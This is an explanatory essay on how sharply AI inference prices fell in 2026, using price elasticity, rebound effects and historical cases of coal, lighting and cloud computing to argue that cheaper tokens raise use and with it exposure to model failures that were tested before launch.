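# How falling inference prices change the use of AI models and the risks that come with it

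## Prices, demand and exposure: the terms and the question

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer or an action, and it happens every time someone uses the model. Developers sell inference by the token, a small chunk of text, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply from year to year. Lower prices encourage people to use models more, to give them work that wasn't worth the cost before, and to spend less time checking the results. But developers do much of their safety testing before a model goes on sale, when they cannot know how cheap it will become or how heavily people will use it.

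A price cut in the summer of 2026 shows the difficulty. On 9 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released three models, the flagship Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheapest, Luna. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed Luna's launch price as $1 per million tokens sent to the model and $6 per million tokens the model generates. On 30 July the company cut both prices by 80 per cent, to $0.20 and $1.20. It also cut Terra's price by 20 per cent but did not change Sol's standard price. The cuts came three weeks after the launch, though according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, such cuts often come months after one.

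OpenAI attributed the price cut to efficiency improvements in its models, the systems that run them and the software that connects them to tools, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). It had published some figures a day earlier in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Sol had rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, which helped lower the cost of serving by 20 per cent. A better method of drafting several tokens at once had made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains add up, a token costs about 30 per cent less to produce, well short of the 80 per cent price cut. OpenAI also wrote that spreading requests better across its machines had "dramatically reduced" costs, but gave no number, so efficiency may account for more of the cut than the published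 figures do. Competition probably contributed too. Axios pointed to cheaper Chinese models, and Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) pointed to customers who had grown wary of their AI bills.

OpenAI announced no change to Luna, and its developer documentation, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, lists only one version, so the safety assessment from launch day, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), still described the model on sale. In that assessment, OpenAI rated Luna "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability, one level below the top of its scale, and judged that its safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. What can we still learn from such an assessment once the price has dropped by four fifths and people may be using the model several times as much? The findings about what Luna can do should still hold, since the model is the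 same. But they may not be a good guide to how many times it will go wrong, or to how it will behave in jobs that nobody would have given it at the old price.

When OpenAI sharply cut the price of the existing version of Luna, it issued no new system card and mentioned no fresh assessment. A week later it put a new version of Luna into ChatGPT and published a system card for it, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI does keep checking its models after launch. The July card commits it to continuous automated red teaming, meaning machine-run attempts to make the model misbehave, and on 3 August OpenAI added results from a new tool of that kind.

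### Tokens and how buyers pay for them

A token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers usually charge different rates for input, output and cached input tokens. Input tokens are everything the buyer sends, including the question, instructions and any documents. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including the "reasoning" tokens that many models produce before they answer. The buyer pays for reasoning tokens even though they aren't part of the visible answer, so a one-line reply can cost more than its length suggests. Cached input tokens are text the model has processed recently, which lets the provider reuse the earlier computation. For Luna, they cost a tenth of the normal input price, with a small surcharge for initially storing the text.

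Suppose a company uses Luna to sort customers' emails. Each request contains 2,000 input tokens, most of them standing instructions, and the model generates 100 output tokens. At launch prices, a million emails cost $2,000 for input and $600 for output, or $2,600 in all. After the cut, the same work costs $520. If 1,600 of the 2,000 input tokens are identical in every request and come from the cache, the bill falls to about $232, excluding the surcharge.

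Caching matters most for agents. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, with little or no human input between them. At each step, the software typically sends the model the instructions and the task history again. OpenAI's engineers give the example of a task that needs 30 model requests, and the buyer pays for each one. A lower token price therefore doesn't always make a finished job cheaper, because the model may need many more tokens.

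For the same reason, "the price of AI" can mean at least two things. The constant-capability price is the lowest price for a fixed level of performance on a benchmark, a standard test. It can fall even if no listed price changes, because a new model may do the old model's work for less. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) noted that it was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Luna, which still cost $0.20 and $1.20. The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, and it moves when buyers switch models as well as when prices change. Imagine a firm that in early July divided its input tokens equally between Sol at $5 and Luna at $1, paying an average of $3 per million. After Luna's price is cut to $0.20, the firm gives Sol 80 per cent of the work. Its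 average rises to $4.04, although no price has gone up.

Not every user pays by the token. Software developers mostly do, because they buy metered access through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. They can buy it from the model's developer or from a cloud company. Amazon's cloud business lowered its Luna price by the same 80 per cent on the same day as OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). Subscribers pay a flat fee for a limited amount of use. OpenAI left its subscription prices and usage budgets unchanged on 30 July, but work done with Luna began to use fewer credits, so subscribers could do more of it for the same money. People on a free tier pay nothing, so cheaper inference affects them only when the provider raises their limits or offers them a better model.

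Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. An organisation that runs such a model itself pays for chips and electricity, or for rented machines. An extra token costs it very little until the hardware is fully busy. The model's developer keeps no record of this use and cannot restrict it.

### Growth in use and growth in spending

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity used for a one per cent change in price. Economists use it to measure how strongly buyers respond to price. The figure is normally negative because quantity rises when price falls, but the minus sign is commonly dropped. If customers buy 100 million tokens at $1 per million, they spend $100. Suppose the price then falls by 10 per cent, to $0.90. If they now buy 105 million tokens, use has risen by 5 per cent, the elasticity is 0.5, and they spend $94.50.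 If they buy 120 million, the elasticity is 2 and they spend $108. They use more in both cases, but spend more only in the second, where the extra quantity outweighs the lower price. The dividing line is an elasticity of one.

For a cut as large as Luna's, simple percentages mislead, and it is better to work with ratios. If the elasticity has a constant value ε, then multiplying the price by *p* multiplies use by *p*^(−ε). Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of *p*^(1−ε). With *p* below one, this factor is greater than one only if ε is greater than one. An 80 per cent cut means that *p* is 0.2, and a few hypothetical elasticities give these results:

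| Elasticity | Use after the cut, compared with before | Spending after the cut, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0.20 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.24 times |

In the row for an elasticity of 0.5, the seller loses more than half of its revenue, yet people use the model more than twice as much, so there are more than twice as many chances for it to do harm. Investors have good reason to care whether the elasticity of demand for AI exceeds one, because the return on data centres depends on spending. Risk, however, depends on use, which grows as prices fall at any elasticity above zero. An argument that AI demand is "inelastic", meaning that its elasticity is below one, may therefore be bad news for a company's shareholders but offer little reassurance about accidents.

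Two related terms concern the use of resources such as electricity or computing power. The rebound effect is the extra use that an efficiency gain causes, which offsets part or all of the saving. Suppose a data centre consumes 100 units of electricity a day and its engineers halve the electricity that each token needs. If use stayed the same, consumption would fall to 50 units. If cheaper tokens lead customers to use 40 per cent more of them, consumption falls only to 70 units. The extra use offsets 20 of the 50 units that would have been saved, a rebound of 40 per cent. If use doubles, the rebound is 100 per cent and nothing is saved. If use more than doubles, total consumption is higher than before the improvement, which economists call the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century.

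The Jevons paradox coincides with an elasticity above one when the price falls exactly in step with the resources needed per token, though people often treat the two as the same in every case. When a company cuts its price by more than its efficiency has improved, total computing can rise even though customers spend less. If the two gains OpenAI quantified were Luna's entire efficiency improvement, for instance, an elasticity of about 0.23 would be enough for Luna to use more total computing than before the cut.

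### From use to exposure

Tokens are a billing unit and a poor measure of danger. A model can use a million tokens to summarise a few long reports or to make thousands of separate decisions about people's insurance claims. Three further terms connect use with harm. A model's deployment surface is the full range of users, tasks, settings and permissions across which it is used. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the model could cause a given harm. The per-use failure rate is the probability that one use of a given kind leads to that harm.

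For the email sorter, each email is a chance for the model to misfile an urgent complaint, so exposure to that harm rises in proportion to the number of emails. Exposure to the accidental deletion of customer records stays at zero, however many emails arrive, until someone gives the model permission to delete records. Granting that permission enlarges the deployment surface and can matter more than a tenfold increase in volume. Volume can still get very large, since OpenAI's published limits allow a customer in the highest usage tier to send Luna 30,000 requests a minute, or about 43 million a day.

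Both kinds of growth were visible or expected on the day of the price cut. OpenAI predicted that analysing large collections of documents, classifying customer interactions and routine programming could "become economical to run broadly". It also gave Luna a different kind of job, reviewing the actions of OpenAI's coding agent in a mode where the user does not have to approve each one. According to a post on the company's developer forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, Luna replaced an older model in this role at roughly a tenth of the cost. If Luna makes a mistake as reviewer, it may let another model's dangerous action through.

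Some growth in a model's use comes from users switching from another supplier. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog note also titled *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, reported that he had switched a demonstration website from a Google model to Luna because of the new price. The switch raised Luna's exposure and lowered the Google model's, but may have left the world's total unchanged. Whether it made anything safer or more dangerous depends on which model fails less often at that task.

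Many pre-release tests try to measure how often a model fails per use. For the July system card, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had Sol rewrite the final reply, and used software to count the replies that broke its rules. The forecast rate for disallowed sexual content was 0.07 per cent, up from 0.05 per cent for the previous model, and OpenAI accepted the increase partly because "the absolute rate remains low". OpenAI was judging the rate rather than the total number of violations. At 0.07 per cent, a million ChatGPT replies would include 700 violations and five million would include 3,500, before any filters outside the model catch some of them. OpenAI ran this simulation for Sol but not for Luna, and a sample of old ChatGPT conversations would reveal little about a model that companies call millions of times a day to label documents.

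A fall in the cost of inference raises expected harm only if several conditions hold. Sellers have to pass the saving on. Buyers have to respond by using models more, or for new things, and some of the new use has to be in settings where a failure would hurt someone and no human would catch it in time. The failure rate per use must also not drop fast enough to cancel the growth in exposure. It might do so, since cheaper inference also makes more automatic checking affordable. If all these conditions hold, expected harm rises with exposure, in the simplest case in direct proportion. Tests before release may then miss failures too rare to show up in a few thousand trials but common enough to occur daily at full volume.

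One possible response is a usage-scaled assessment, which is a safety assessment whose depth or frequency depends on how much, and how, the developer expects people to use the model. A company might repeat its tests when monthly requests pass some threshold, or when customers start giving the model a new kind of permission. This would take time and money, which would be wasted if use hardly changed with price, or if models failed no more often on new tasks than on tested ones. But if use grows several times over and much of the growth is in untested tasks, an assessment done at launch covers a shrinking share of what the model does, even though the model itself has not changed.

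## How far inference prices have fallen, and for whom

Published estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from no clear fall to a 900-fold fall in a year. They differ mainly because some track the list price of a named model, while others track the price of a fixed level of capability, the average price paid or the cost of a finished task. These measures can move in opposite directions, and which one a buyer notices depends on what they use AI for.

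### List prices

List prices are easy to collect, but until 2026 they hid much of the progress. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. In an average week, sellers changed the price of only 1.8 per cent of closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, compared with 5.5 per cent of open-weight models. Developers of closed models usually released a better model at the old price. For example, Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

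List prices moved a lot in 2026, first up and then down. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, as 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) defended the increase by saying that the new model was more intelligent and needed fewer tokens. A price war followed, which Woolf (2026) traced date by date in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The table shows how the price of OpenAI's main model for demanding work changed, in dollars per million tokens.

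| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | – | 15 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 30 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after a cut | 4 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 0.10 | 10 |

Prices had doubled by July, but by the end of September they were a fifth to a third lower than at the start of the year.

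Prices fell most for the cheapest models. By November, according to Willison (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember cost the same as GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Anthropic's previous cheap model, Haiku 4.5, had cost ten times as much. The low rates apply only to shorter prompts, and Haiku 5.5 costs five times more once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, which is 80 times as much as the cheap models but a fifth less than the models they replaced.

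A list price can also mislead because a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Each model has a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and developers sometimes change it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June, its standard price per token matched Sonnet 4.6's, with an introductory discount of a third. Willison ran the same documents through both tokenizers. The new one produced 42 per cent more tokens for an English text, 33 per cent more for a Spanish one and 1 per cent more for a Chinese one. The discount, which Anthropic later made permanent, therefore cut the cost of processing the Chinese text by about a third and the English text by about 5 per cent.

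### The price of a fixed level of ability

In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how fast the price of a fixed level of capability was falling. For a range of scores on six benchmarks, it recorded the cheapest model that reached each score at each date and fitted a line through the falling prices. GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions in March 2023, when it cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53 per cent at $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores and benchmarks it studied, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

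The 900-fold figure comes from the steepest series in Epoch AI's data, which tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions and contains four models released within seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 60-fold. The annual rate near 900-fold assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

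Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got a much lower figure, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because they priced the whole test instead of the token. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, so a model that "thinks" at length before answering counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to October 2025:

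log(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time in years) + error

The score is transformed to suit percentages. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost over time for models with equal scores. If it is −2, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, each year. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the estimated price decline was slower by almost a factor of two.

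Their estimates for separate score ranges differ even more. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Prices therefore fall much faster for buyers who need abilities that were new last year than for buyers whose work any old model could do. For programming tasks taken from real software projects, the closest of their benchmarks to the work of agents, they had only 21 prices, too few to show that costs had fallen at all.

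Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues estimated, prices would fall 25- to 100-fold in two years. The two studies cover different dates, and Demirer and colleagues counted only the price of input tokens, which leaves out the extra output of reasoning models. Their figure may be right for someone giving a model long documents, but for harder problems I would trust a cost that includes all the tokens.

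The prices of the best models have clearly fallen less than those of other models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted 62 landmark prices since 2020 into three tiers and fitted an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one. Flagship models showed no steady decline, as the fitted line explained only 3 per cent of the variation. However, Du defined the tiers by price, with flagships being anything above $5 per million input tokens. A model that becomes much cheaper therefore drops out of its tier, which makes every tier look more stable than the market is. Comparing individual models avoids this problem and still shows a slow decline at the top. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 in November 2026, less than a fourfold drop in over three and a half years.

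### What buyers pay on average

Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) used the accounts of American businesses that manage their spending through Ramp, and found that the average price they paid fell from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in the year to March 2025. Demirer and colleagues found little change on OpenRouter during 2025. Buyers there paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens all year, although the model behind the typical token became steadily more capable. Half of OpenRouter's recent traffic was programming and its customers were disproportionately start-ups, so the two groups of buyers differed.

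The average inference price fell quickly in 2026. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported two indexes in October. Silicon Data's index, which weights prices by the volume sold, had fallen 54 per cent, from $2.07 in late May to less than $1. Ramp's index, which covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48 per cent from $1.22 in late February. The fall was uneven between the two companies. In early September, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) put the average at 48 cents for OpenAI and 90 cents for Anthropic.

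The direction of these indexes is more informative than their levels. Ramp revises its figures, and in September its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) had given the year's peak as $1.15. A separate Ramp price guide, which used a different basis, put the April average at $0.72.

### The cost of a finished task

For people who use a model to complete tasks, the natural measure of price is the cost per completed task, which is the total price of the tokens used, including those spent on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks completed. This cost can change by much less than the list price. OpenAI doubled the price per token for GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* noted that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found its tests cost only 20 per cent more to run, because the model used fewer tokens.

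Real customers did less well, as OpenRouter found from the bills of users who had switched from GPT-5.4 to the new model. They paid 49 to 92 per cent more per million tokens. Costs rose most for users with short prompts, because the new model's answers to them were no shorter than GPT-5.4's, while its answers to prompts above 10,000 tokens were 19 to 34 per cent shorter. OpenRouter measured cost per token, so its figure would not include any saving from finishing a job in fewer requests.

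The cheap models of autumn 2026 show the same gap. In the Artificial Analysis results that Willison reproduced, GPT-6 Luna cost about $0.10 per task at its second-highest reasoning level or above, and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost about $0.25, although the two have the same basic price. At its low setting, Haiku cost $0.04 per task but scored much worse. Among the expensive models, running the full set of tests cost $13,129 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $5,324 for GPT-6 Astra, although these two also have the same list prices for input and output.

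Over longer periods, the cost of a task of fixed difficulty has fallen steeply. OpenAI estimated that after its July price cut, Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. That is the seller's own comparison for one favourable model. People also keep choosing harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because the new models were larger and reasoned for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that current training methods work largely by getting models to make use of longer outputs, which would keep inference costs high. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of ability still falls fast. Both claims can be true, since a new ability may be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year later.

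Cost per task, when measured on benchmarks, leaves out the cost of checking the output. Benchmarks have known answers, but an office that uses AI to draft contracts must also pay someone to find the mistakes. If a cheaper model makes more mistakes, the office saves less overall than it saves on tokens.

### Why prices fell

Better algorithms account for a large part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate their effect by studying only open-weight models, which any company with suitable chips can offer, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3-fold a year. One source of this improvement is the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only part of its network for each token. Du cites a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters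 but uses only 37 billion at a time, which cuts the computing per token about 18-fold.

Du attributed essentially all of the fall in costs to software and design, and none to chips. But he measured the contribution of software and design as a residual, the part of the fall that the other factors in his model didn't explain. A seller accepting a lower profit margin would also add to this residual, so it probably overstates technical progress.

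Improvements to serving software are easier to identify, but each one is smaller. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used its coding agent to study weeks of traffic and find a better way to divide requests among a chip's cores, which sped up token generation by more than 20 per cent. The gains behind Luna's price cut were similar in size. Such gains compound, but it takes about nine of 20 per cent each to make a token five times cheaper.

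Competition accounted for some of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the middle range of scores, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open-weight ones, which suggests that margins shrank. Du cites DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which launched at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1. During the price war of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced cheaper models on 22 September. But Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing than its predecessor, so competition was not the only cause of the price cuts.

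Caching lowers the average price per token even when the main list prices stay the same. According to Ramp, businesses paid $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 in April, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $30 for output. Unless they had large discounts, at least four fifths of their tokens must have been cached input, priced at $0.50. Agents raise this share because they resend the same history repeatedly. Sellers have also cut the price of cached input. Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 at the same price as Fable 5, $10 for input and $50 for output, but cut the price of cached input by 75 per cent. Woolf estimated that this made coding agents 70 to 75 per cent cheaper to run.

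That seems too high. On the day Fable 5 came out, Willison used about 59 million tokens for $83. Cached input made up 98 per cent of the tokens but, at $1 per million, only about 70 per cent of the bill. The later discount would have saved him about half of that bill, which is still a large cut for a model whose headline price had not changed.

Some use is subsidised, or appears to be. Willison wrote in June that he paid OpenAI and Anthropic $100 each for a month's use that would have cost about $1,000 at each company's list prices. The companies lose money on a customer like him if serving the tokens costs them more than a tenth of the list price. Meta offers a different kind of discount. It charges customers who let it use their data $0.10 and $0.20 for its Muse Spark 1.2 model, instead of $1.25 and $4.25.

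Buyers also lowered the average price by moving to cheaper models. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that the fall reflected both this and price cuts, and Ramp's figures allow a rough comparison of the two. Between early August and early September, the share of tokens going to frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from 53 to 45 per cent. If those eight percentage points had all moved from GPT-5.5, at $1.42, to the cheapest model in Ramp's April guide, at $0.07, the average would have dropped by 11 cents. In the same weeks OpenAI's average price fell by about 29 cents and Anthropic's by about 25. Price cuts and caching therefore probably lowered the average more than switching did, although this comparison leaves out switching among the cheaper models, such as from Terra to Luna.

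### Dearer chips and the chance of a reversal

While tokens were getting cheaper, the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in the rental price of the H100, an older Nvidia GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). The investor Tunguz cited an index that showed the newer B200 rising from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, so cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain the fall in token prices that followed.

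In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concluded in November that the industry was selling below cost and that the gap was growing. Rising chip rents and falling token prices do suggest that margins are shrinking. If a company's rent rose as much as the B200's and its token price fell as much as Silicon Data's index, it would need to produce about 4.7 times as many tokens per hour of chip time to keep the same margin. But these indexes alone cannot show whether tokens sell below cost, because that also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour and on what large companies pay under long contracts instead of on the spot market. Part of the fall in the average price also comes from cached tokens, which need little computing.

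Some prices could go up again. In April GitHub, Microsoft's software-hosting business, tightened the limits on its coding assistant because agents were using far more computing than its plans allowed for. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 and scheduled those prices to double on 1 December. But forecasts of rising prices have a poor record. In spring The Decoder expected increases to continue as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public, but the price war began within months.

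Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise again. If a closed model becomes too expensive, its customers can switch to an open-weight model that many companies sell. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten suppliers each. The limit is weaker for the most capable models, which may have no open equivalent, and licences can weaken it further. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with it before selling access to the model.

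For estimating exposure, the most useful measure is the cost of a finished task at a fixed level of ability, because that cost determines whether a job is worth giving to a model. The average price paid is a poor substitute. On OpenRouter, it stayed flat in 2025 while the cost of any given ability fell sharply, so it did not reflect the many jobs that became affordable. The average is useful mainly for converting spending into a number of tokens.

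If the cost of a given ability falls 5-fold a year, progress cancels a doubling of prices in about five months. At 10-fold a year, it takes under four. At the 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the least demanding work, it would take 16 months, so the effects of a price rise would last longest for the simple, high-volume jobs that already run on the cheapest models.

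## What coal, lighting and cloud computing show about rebound

Economists have studied how people respond to falling costs for longer in energy than in any other field. Better engines, boilers and lamps made motion, heat and light much cheaper. In a few cases people used so much more of these services that they burned more fuel than before, but in most household cases they used more and still saved fuel.

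### Jevons on coal

Jevons (1865) argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines and furnaces would exhaust Britain's coal sooner. Many people in Britain in the 1860s hoped that this efficiency would make the coal last longer.

Jevons's main example was iron. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, its owner makes more profit, which attracts investors who build more furnaces. The price of iron falls and people buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons accepted that this might not happen within every industry, but he thought that growth in one would create business for others, which would burn more coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds. Their total coal use had still risen tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

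Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so, Jevons wrote, it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers reduced the waste step by step. A bushel of coal lifted an average of 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot in the old atmospheric engines, and 80 million in the best engine of the mid-nineteenth century. Each improvement made new jobs worth doing, and Jevons listed some that he expected next. For example, the steam plough was not yet clearly cheaper than horses, but he expected a more efficient engine to make it so.

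Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought that if families lit smaller fires, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground. For industry, he could not know how much coal Britain would have burned without the better engines. Population and trade were growing anyway, so part of the tenfold rise in Scotland's coal use might have happened without the efficiency gains.

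### Direct and indirect rebound

Modern economists divide the rebound effect into parts. *Energy efficiency and consumption* (Greening, Greene and Difiglio, 2000) describes the direct part, in which greater efficiency lowers the price of a service, such as a warm room or a kilometre of travel, so people use more of it. Severin Borenstein separated two reasons for this in a 2015 analysis. The service is cheaper relative to other things (the substitution effect), and people have money left over (the income effect).

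Indirect rebound happens elsewhere in the economy. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007) gives the example of drivers of efficient cars who spend what they save on petrol on an overseas flight. Factories with lower costs may also expand, and lower demand for energy may reduce its price, which encourages everyone to use more. Direct and indirect rebound add up to the economy-wide effect. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) surveys attempts to measure it. The table shows some of those results alongside Sorrell's estimates for single household services.

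| What became more efficient | How researchers estimated the rebound | Rebound | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home heating, mostly in the US and Britain | 15 evaluations, most comparing homes before and after an improvement | Under 30%, direct only | Sorrell |
| Driving in rich countries | Review of statistical studies | Under 30%, perhaps near 10%, direct only | Sorrell |
| British homes and cars | Model of household spending, plus the emissions caused by other purchases | 41% for gas, 48% for electricity, 78% for car fuel | Stern |
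| All sectors of the US economy | Theoretical model with US data and a fixed labour supply | 38% | Stern |
| US economy, 1960–2011 | Model fitted to history, then run again without the efficiency gains | 102% | Stern |
| US economy, 1992–2016 | Statistical analysis of monthly energy use, energy prices and output | About 100% | Stern |

The heating result is less precise than it looks. Homes saved 10 to 50 per cent less energy than engineers had predicted, but behaviour explained only part of the shortfall, and poor installation and optimistic predictions explained some of the rest. Rooms became about 0.4 to 0.8°C warmer, and about half of that increase occurred because an insulated house cools more slowly even if nobody touches the thermostat. Most of the evaluations had no control group.

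The economy-wide evidence is weaker still. Stern, who co-wrote the monthly analysis, concedes that critics could question whether it or the 102 per cent study had isolated an improvement in efficiency. The monthly analysis treats any change in energy use that output, prices and past trends do not explain as a change in efficiency, although it could have other causes. In another model of the British economy, rebound ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent depending on the values the modeller assumed. The direct estimates for households are therefore the most reliable, and they are well below the level at which Jevons's paradox begins.

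### Two centuries of lighting

Among services whose prices have collapsed, lighting has the longest record. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) reconstructs the price and use of artificial light in Britain from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. Between 1800 and 1900, the inflation-adjusted price of light fell 32-fold and use per person rose about 230-fold. Between 1900 and 2000, the price fell another 100-fold, but use per person rose only about 50-fold.

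People were also getting richer, so Fouquet and Pearson used a statistical model to separate the effect of price from that of income. They estimated the price elasticity over every fifty-year period, then averaged the estimates covering each year. The elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to 1.7 in the 1860s, then fell and stayed between 0.4 and 0.9 throughout the twentieth century. By these estimates, more efficient lighting increased the energy used for lighting in the nineteenth century and reduced it in the twentieth, other things being equal.

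The peak came when light was becoming affordable and available. Gas companies laid pipes to the homes of the upper and middle classes, and from the 1860s kerosene lamps brought better light to poorer households. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only relieves the darkness, but enough light lets people work, study and meet friends at night. Once these activities were part of everyday life, further price cuts had less effect.

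The exact figures are uncertain. Fouquet and Pearson left out the model's implausible results for income in part of the mid-nineteenth century, and they warn that the elasticities could be artefacts of their method. A simple calculation counts against an earlier proposal by Jeff Tsao and Paul Waide, based on data from six continents, that the elasticity is close to one at all times. If use had risen in proportion to income and to the fall in price, it would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth, far from the actual growth in either century.

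Even at the twentieth century's weaker price elasticity of 0.6, a 100-fold fall in the price of light raises its use about 16-fold. Rising incomes can account for the rest of the growth.

Rebound also varies between people at the same time. Fouquet and Pearson cite a rebound of 5 to 20 per cent for household lighting from the survey by Greening and colleagues, but 50 to 200 per cent for poor rural households in India in the 1990s, which had far more unmet need for light.

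### Estimates for cloud computing

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers by the hour, resembles inference more closely than coal or lighting does. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects three estimates of its price elasticity. One study put it at 1.2 for Amazon's rented computers in 2013, when the market was young. A 2026 study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, with one category of large customers slightly above one. A third, from 2025, found about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between machines at a fixed price and cheaper ones that the provider might take back.

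If these figures applied to an 80 per cent price cut like Luna's, use would rise to 2.2 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.9 times at 1.2. The estimates look like those for lighting, where the response was strong early and weaker later, but three studies with different methods and customers cannot establish a trend. The estimates may also overstate the growth in total computing, because when one type of machine becomes cheaper, some of its new customers have moved from another type.

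Hull and Sattath needed an elasticity because they were studying proposed cryptocurrencies that would pay people to do useful computing, making that computing cheaper for its buyers. In their model, if the payments are small compared with the market, electricity use rises when the elasticity exceeds one. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, modelled the same idea with AI inference as the useful work. He assumed an elasticity above one without measuring it, but two of the three cloud estimates are mostly or entirely below one.

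### What makes a rebound large

Rebound is large when many people want a service but cannot yet afford it. Savery's engine had almost no users, so its use had plenty of room to grow. Sorrell gives the modern example of people who buy their first air conditioner because efficient units have become cheap to run. Inference fits this description well, at least for new abilities, because models can do many jobs that are not yet worth the cost. It fits less well for people who already chat with a free model as much as they like.

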